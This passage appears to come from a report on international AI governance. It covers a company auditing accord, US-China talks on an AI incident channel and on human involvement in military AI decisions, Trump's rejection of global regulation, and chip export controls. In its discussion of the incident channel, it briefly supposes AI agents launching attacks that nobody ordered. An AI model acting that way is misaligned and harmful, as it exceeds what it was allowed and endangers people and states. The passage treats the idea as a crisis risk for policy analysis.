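These commitments are more specific than the original promises, and outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors. But none of the published terms limits how capable a model may be, how much computing power a company may use or how fast it may work. A company could meet every deadline and train a superintelligent system in February. The accord could still help if it leads to common auditing standards, because a later agreement to slow down would need them.

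### The talks between the United States and China

In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the US wants the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents.

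Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. He also said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI, so a developer could follow it and still build a more capable model.

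On the day of the meeting, Trump ruled out stronger international limits. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" AI, while Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". The US and China were still due to work out the details of the incident channel that day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

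An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, including one caused by agents that nobody had ordered to attack. It would also help under a deterrence scheme, where a state might mistake an accident for sabotage. But neither country has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres or count its chips, so neither could be confident that the other had stopped.

The United States has instead tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips, and tightened the rules again three days before the summit. This may prolong the near-human period in China, but it leaves American companies free to continue. It could also make a later agreement harder to enforce. Aguirre's plan relies on controlling the few companies that make advanced chips, and Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few Nvidia H200s as they tried to develop their own chips. He thinks they are probably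 many years behind. If they catch up, an agreement to limit computing power will have to cover Chinese factories that foreign inspectors can enter only with Beijing's permission.
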